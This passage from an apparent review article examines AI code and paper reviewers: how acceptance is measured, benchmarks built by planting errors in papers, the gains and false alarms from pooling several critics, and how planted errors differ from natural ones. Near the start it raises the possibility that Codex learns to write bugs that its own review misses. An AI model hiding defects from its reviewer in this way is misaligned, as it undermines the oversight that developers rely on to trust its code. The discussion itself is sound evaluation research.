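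The other 64% received no comments but may still have contained bugs. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz observed that some people had already begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe. OpenAI recommends using Codex in addition to human reviewers. The team also saw fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes, but it gives no figures, and better code in the pull requests themselves could have had the same effect.

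The comparison between 46% and 53% matters because the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. It might miss the same bugs in both roles, or learn to write bugs that its own review doesn't catch. Trębacz and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ. The test can't rule out the worst case, in which Codex has learned to hide certain bugs from its reviewer. The reviewer wouldn't comment on those bugs, and developers could go on accepting its other comments at the same rate.

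### Acceptance is not the same as correctness

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), which surveys industrial studies of AI reviewers, notes that a code change after a comment shows only that a response was recorded. A developer may follow a false suggestion because the change is harmless and making it is quicker than arguing, or may change the line for another reason. A developer may also agree with a correct comment but postpone the fix, so no change follows.

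Two large independent studies show how much the results depend on the definition of acceptance. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) analysed 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects and checked whether someone had marked the discussion as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined reviews in 300 projects and counted a code suggestion as adopted only if the final code moved closer to it and the change survived until the merge.

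| Source | What counts as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 46% on Codex's code, 53% on human code |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code, or something close to it, is merged | AI reviewers 16.6%, human reviewers 56.5% |

Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to an unresolved comment. In 67, the developer rejected the comment as wrong, in 114 the developer accepted it without marking it as resolved, and in another 112 the code was intentional. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted and found that 28.7% were incorrect. In 24.0% of cases, the developer had fixed the problem differently, so the criticism may have been right even though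 the proposed code was not used. Both samples relied on people's replies, and most unresolved comments in the first study had none.

Acceptance also depends on what a reviewer comments on. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, developers accepted 75.5% of comments that included ready-made code and 64.6% of those without it. They accepted comments about maintainability slightly more often than comments about functional defects. Functional defects made up 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but 18.1% of Copilot's, so Copilot's higher acceptance rate doesn't show that it was right more often. A company that trained its reviewer to maximize acceptance could produce one that makes easy suggestions, some of them barely worth posting under the expected-value rule.

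Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, since engineers may ignore a false comment without marking it. After Anthropic introduced the reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the reviewer's comments were correct.

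Even a change in response to a valid comment may not solve the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. The first revision only reformats the code. The second rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, and the third fixes both. A fourth revision then changes a helper function, and the original function accepts zero again. Only the third revision is correct, but a system that treats any change to the criticized line as a repair would close the issue after the first.

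Alenezi tested this rule on artificial revision histories containing 441 problems. Among the versions in which a problem remained, the rule wrongly classified 72.9% as resolved. Because the histories were artificial, this doesn't indicate how often the error happens in real projects. Alenezi's alternative keeps a few tests for each problem and reruns them whenever the code they depend on changes. With three tests per problem, this method wrongly classified 11% as resolved and caught 80.4% of the problems that came back.

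### Tests built from known bugs

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how long the new reviewer could think, testing it on issues in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues. More thinking mainly reduced false alarms and improved the reviewer's confidence estimates. When the reviewer had less time to think, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code, which is a reason for caution about reviewing AI-written code with little computation.

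These results support the claim that checking code can take less compute than writing it, but only for bugs that a similar reviewer had already found. Suppose the test contains ten known bugs. With a small compute budget, the reviewer reports eight of them and nothing else. With a large one, it reports the same eight plus three real bugs that nobody had noticed. Its measured recall remains 80%, and if the test treats unknown findings as errors, its measured precision falls from 100% to 73% even though the review is better. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to check any new findings.

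In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reviewers that gave only a verdict appeared to reject 10.6% of correct programs, even after an audit of the test. Adjudicators then examined the disputed cases and found that many of the supposedly correct programs had real defects, which lowered the rate to 3.7%.

To test Codex on known bugs, Datadog ran it on reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents. An incident shows that a bug was real and serious without relying on anyone's opinion of a review comment. But to learn how many false alarms the reviewer would raise, a team also has to run it on ordinary pull requests and have someone check what it reports.

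## 2025 to 2026: planted errors in research papers, and what pooling critics adds

Research papers rarely come with a record proving that an error was real, as a past incident does for a bug. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, point out that authors who withdraw a paper often don't say exactly what was wrong with it. Researchers have therefore tested automated reviewers by planting errors in papers, as OpenAI's contractors did in short programs.

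### Errors that break a main claim

FLAWS, published in November 2025, tests whether a model can find an error that invalidates one of a paper's main claims. Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference and had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant the errors. Each model worked in four steps:

1. It lists the paper's main claims, choosing ones that evidence could refute.
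2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds. The error must be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone.
3. A fresh copy of the model discards errors that are invalid or too easy.
4. Another copy reads the altered paper, knowing that it contains an error. If it finds the error, the researchers throw that error out.

The last step is stricter than the rule for tampering, which required a critic to miss the bug only once in three attempts. Of the 9,154 errors GPT 5 planted, 632 survived, as did 1,560 of the 4,025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro planted. The final test contains 713 errors, each in its own copy of a paper. People checked a sample of 118 and considered 110 valid.

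The model under test reads the altered paper and returns up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT 5 did best of the five models tested, all from 2025. Its top passage contained the error 9.0% of the time, and at least one of its top ten did 39.1% of the time. For the other four models, the top-ten figure was between 20% and 35%.

GPT 5 would probably catch a larger share of errors chosen without this filter, since the researchers had removed those the planting model could find. The scoring is also lenient because it checks only the error's location. A model that quotes the right passage but objects for a bad reason still gets credit, whereas CriticGPT's raters required a description of the bug.

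### Reading every passage

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, from June 2026, covers more fields and more kinds of error. Its researchers had a model plant 3,365 errors in 74 preprints from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. A reviewer gets credit only if a comment quotes the altered text and a judge model decides that the explanation identifies the planted error.

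The best system was OpenAIReview, which comes from a University of Chicago lab, not OpenAI. It splits a paper into passages of up to about 8,000 characters and reviews them in order. With each passage, the model also gets the five passages before it, the two after it, and a running summary of the notation, definitions, theorems, assumptions and claims so far. A separate call then updates the summary. If section 2 defines n as the number of patients and section 6 uses it for the number of hospitals, the model can detect the conflict from the summary without rereading the whole paper. A final call merges duplicate comments.

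The researchers compared this with a single prompt asking the same model to review the whole paper. These are GPT-5.5's results on 24 of the papers:

| Type of error | Example | Found with one prompt | Found passage by passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A plus sign in an equation becomes a minus | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Claim | A theorem about continuous functions on a compact set loses the word "compact" | 67.0% | 83.3% |
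| Reasoning | A proof covers only positive numbers but concludes that the result holds for all | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Experimental | The text calls a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| All | | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The improvement came mostly from finding errors in prose. A wrong sign is often visible within one equation, so a summary of earlier sections does little to help find it. Weaker models gained more, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rising from 31.0% to 55.8%.

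Like Force Sampling Beam Search, this procedure keeps the critic from stopping early. But it makes the critic examine every passage and lets it report no problems, which should produce fewer forced objections.

However, the comparison did not hold cost equal. When the researchers ran the two strongest models on a separate set of papers, passage-by-passage reviews cost $177 and single-prompt reviews cost $27. The researchers did not test merging six single-prompt reviews, which would have cost about the same as one passage-by-passage review. On the weaker papers in that set, GPT-5.5 wrote about 22 comments per paper with OpenAIReview and 7 with one prompt, so some of the higher recall may come from making more comments.

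Two other systems found far fewer of the planted errors. The commercial service Reviewer3 found 26.5%, and the open-source system coarse found 20.7% with its best model, although the researchers did not run it with GPT-5.5. Both systems usually report only five to ten high-priority issues per paper, so they may have left out errors they detected.

### Why a second model can find more than a second reading

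Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types. The first set was so easy that the models quickly exhausted it. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. The results for a selection of reviewers were:

| Reviewer | Date of run (2026) | Errors found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | June | 71 |
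| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer | June | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking | June | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 |
| All general-purpose models together | | 91 |
| All systems together | | 93 |

Pooling different models found 20 more errors than the best model found alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, though Litvak did not vary the temperature. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, six models running in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the planted errors, 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone.

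The reason lies in how a critic's misses are distributed. More readings help if the critic has some chance of finding an error each time, but not if it never notices that error. Suppose two models each find 60 of 100 errors on average, and their blind spots are unrelated:

| How each model misses errors | One reading | Two readings by one model | One reading by each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always finds the same 60 | 60 | 60 | 84 |
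| It has a 60% chance of finding each error | 60 | 84 | 84 |

A second reading by the same model helps only if its misses vary from one reading to the next, while a second model helps either way. Litvak's models behaved as if their misses were fixed, but Dong's code reviewer nearly tripled its recall over eight readings. FLAWS also suggests that rereading can help. GPT 5 found 30.9% of the planted errors that a copy of it had missed during filtering, although a looser matching rule and a different file format may explain part of this.

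Different models also miss many of the same errors. If the six models in OpenAIReview had missed errors independently, together they would have found more than 99% of the errors instead of 83.3%.

One reason for repetitive readings may be that instruction training makes a model's answers more alike. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, drew 64 answers to each open-ended question from an instruction-trained model with 3 billion parameters. On a typical question, a program that groups texts by meaning put almost all the answers in one group. The same model without instruction training gave much more varied answers. Raising the temperature made the trained model's answers more varied but lowered their quality by more than the variety was worth. The study tested answers rather than critiques, and the program compared whole texts, so it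 might group two critiques together even if one made an important extra comment.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30, and each contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude shared 52% of their combined finds, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

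The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer, not just a different one. A cheap outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also could not verify some of Claude's review records because those records lack the original output.

Merging code reviews in *SWR-Bench* raised F1 whether the reviews came from one model or several, and recall rose more than precision did.

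Critics can also differ in how they check a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) introduces Skepthical, a reviewer that retrieves cited papers, recalculates numbers with code and checks equations with algebra software. The paper tests Skepthical and eleven other systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the planted misstatements of cited papers, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Making retrieval compulsory mattered, because Claude Code, a coding agent with access to the same online archive, never retrieved a cited paper.

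Skepthical and Claude Code caught the same citation and numerical errors in astrophysics papers hardly more often than chance would predict (a correlation of about 0.04). Each was the best system on one of these two error types, so pooling them looks promising. Skepthical had no advantage on citation errors in machine learning papers, where the models seemed to have learned more of the literature already.

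### Errors of omission

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (registering a study's plan in advance) and about reporting every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about them.

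Pooling critics can't catch errors that all of them miss, and the usual format of critiques may make omissions easier to miss. OpenAIReview, like CriticGPT, attaches each comment to a quoted passage, but a missing sentence can't be quoted. To find an omission, the critic has to know what a paper of that kind should contain and notice that it isn't there. Litvak cites an earlier test in which models struggled to identify deleted text even when they had both the original and the shortened version.

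The scoring in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* has a similar limitation. A comment counts only if it quotes text that the researchers altered, so the test can't measure whether a reviewer notices a missing control experiment. The benchmark does include proofs that leave out a case, because the remaining text then makes a false claim.

A list of required statements might help, since the reviewer could look for each one. Codex caught far more project-specific problems when its instructions stated the project's rules. Litvak did not test a list of required statements, and such a list would cover only omissions that somebody had anticipated.

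### The false alarms that come with pooling

A pooled review contains every real problem that any critic found, but also every false alarm. Litvak did not check whether comments on anything besides the planted errors were correct. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers while finding its 71 errors. The eleven runs in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper before merging duplicates. Whether finding 22 more errors justifies the extra comments depends on how much work it takes to check a comment, as it does for code reviewers.

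Dong's tests on code measured both sides of this trade-off, counting a program as flagged if any reading would have blocked it:

| Material | Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 8 by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code | 20 by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code | 1 by one model | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Scientific code | 8 by the same model | 72.8% | 36.0% |

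On both kinds of code, the additional readings raised the flag rate more for correct programs than for defective ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 general programs are defective. Eight readings by one model would flag 30 defective programs and 144 correct ones, while twenty readings by three models would flag 48 defective programs and 324 correct ones. The share of flagged programs that are defective would drop from 17% to 13%. These figures may overstate the problem, since some programs counted as correct probably have defects the tests don't detect.

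A better critic can catch more defective programs without flagging more correct ones. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the defective general programs than GPT-5.6 Terra did, and about the same share of the correct ones. Dong did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

Another option is to keep only the objections that recur, as *PROBE* does with bug reports. But false alarms can recur too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports 167 cases in which a model rejected a program labelled correct and then reviewed it again. The second review reversed only 28 of these rejections, so requiring two reviews to agree would have removed about a sixth of them. Some of the remaining rejections were probably right, since some labels were wrong.

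Pooling a model with an ordinary program may work better, because they fail in different ways. Dong planted faults in 140 datasets. A program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92 of them, a model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The model flagged 2.9% of the clean datasets, and Dong reports that the program flagged no clean data. This approach requires rules that a program can check, and most arguments in an essay don't have such rules.

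### False alarms on clean papers

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each reviewer a clean copy of every paper, without planted errors. Because a published paper may contain real mistakes, software and panels of language models decided whether each objection to a clean copy was right, clearly wrong or ambiguous. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

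The prompt changed both detection and false alarms. These are the results for two models on the astrophysics papers:

| Model | Prompt | Planted errors found | Objections to clean copies judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 471 words | 52.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5,946 words | 53.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% |
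| GPT-5.5 | 471 words | 68.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5,946 words | 61.3% | 3.4% |

The 471-word prompt named four kinds of error to look for, and the longest prompt also explained in detail how to check for them. For Claude, the longest prompt kept the gain in detection and removed most of the additional false alarms. For GPT-5.5, it removed them but also removed the gain in detection. This pattern did not hold in machine learning, where both longer prompts led to false-alarm rates of 11% to 23%.

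The low rates for most systems probably understate how often a reader would find a comment useless. A model discarded tentative objections and those open to interpretation before the panels judged the rest. Nitpicks don't raise the rate either, because a true but trivial comment is not clearly wrong. The researchers also did not check the false-alarm verdicts against a person's. They did check the detection verdicts on one paper, where an author agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error and the author disagreed.

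Some of the flags on clean items in Dong's tests were also correct, because they pointed to defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while constructing the items.

### What users thought of the comments

Votes from people who use a reviewer give another view of precision. The researchers behind *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6 and analysed 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, a ratio of 1.44 to 1. A language model then read each disliked comment with the paper and assigned a likely reason:

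| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The problem does not exist | 109 | 38.5% |
| The comment is correct, but the user dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| The comment is a nitpick | 49 | 17.3% |
| It asks for an unreasonable amount of detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| The software misread the document | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

Hallucinated problems and nitpicks account for more than half of the dislikes. The researchers checked 26 of the labels and agreed with 23. The disagreements were about whether a correct comment was important or trivial, so the 22.3% probably includes some nitpicks.

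The votes can't be used to estimate precision, because users voted on only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments they saw. People who vote may have stronger opinions than those who don't, and one paper received 41 of the dislikes. Users could also mark a comment as resolved, and they did so for 41% of the comments they disliked but only 24% of those they liked. Some apparently used the button to dismiss bad comments, so counting resolved comments as accepted would be misleading.

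The researchers also compared how many comments OpenAIReview made on papers with good and bad reputations, judging reputation by citations, awards and reviewers' scores. With GPT-5.5, it averaged 15.8 comments on the well-regarded papers and 22.2 on the others. When they paired a paper from each group at random, the less well-regarded one received more comments 83% of the time. This suggests that the comments partly reflect real weaknesses, but if an award-winning paper receives 16 comments, several of them may well be nitpicks.

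### How planted errors differ from natural ones

The highest scores in these tests vary with how the researchers chose the errors:

| Test | How the errors were chosen | Best single system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAWS | The planting model had failed to find them | GPT 5 | 39.1% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | Another model confirmed that they contradicted the paper or broke its logic | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
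| Litvak | A person and Claude made them harder after models found the first set | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Equal numbers of subtle, clear and blatant errors | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | Equal numbers of subtle, clear and blatant errors | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |

The three scores near 71% don't show that current models find about 71% of the errors in papers. Litvak could have raised or lowered the score by choosing easier or harder errors. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests, so all the scores are probably out of date.

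No one knows how common each type of error is in real papers, either. Suppose a critic finds 90% of calculation errors and 20% of omissions. It would find 55% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 34% of real errors if four out of five were omissions. Litvak considered estimating the real mix from what the best reviewers find and correcting for their known misses. This fails for any type of error that no reviewer finds, because there is no count to scale up.

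Planted errors may also stand out more than natural ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compared which paragraphs Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models commented on. Of the paragraphs that at least one of the three flagged, all three flagged 32% in papers with planted errors and 10% in unaltered conference papers. The planted errors seem to have drawn the models to the same places, so pooling different models might add more real problems in ordinary papers than in the test. But the more scattered comments on ordinary papers could also include more false alarms, and nobody checked them one by one.

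Using language models to plant errors adds another risk, because other language models may easily notice those errors. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (Al Sikaiti and Kochmar, 2026) compared writing problems planted by GPT-5 with problems that people had marked in real papers. The planted problems had a similar structure but less varied wording. The structure was similar partly because the researchers set the lengths of the planted passages to match real ones. In an audit of 100 planted problems, 80 were valid and had plausible boundaries. For missing or unclear connections between cited works, only 64% met that standard.

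Human reviewers also raise problems that are hard to plant in one passage. On the same set of conference papers, humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, such as objections that its idea was not new. The AI reviewers commented mostly on notation, claims, experiments and mathematics. A critic could therefore find every planted error and still miss the main reason a human reviewer would reject the paper.

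Collections of natural errors avoid some of these problems but are small. Xi and colleagues describe one in which annotators identified 91 errors in 83 papers, using withdrawal notes and public comments on published work. Such papers may also contain errors that nobody recorded.
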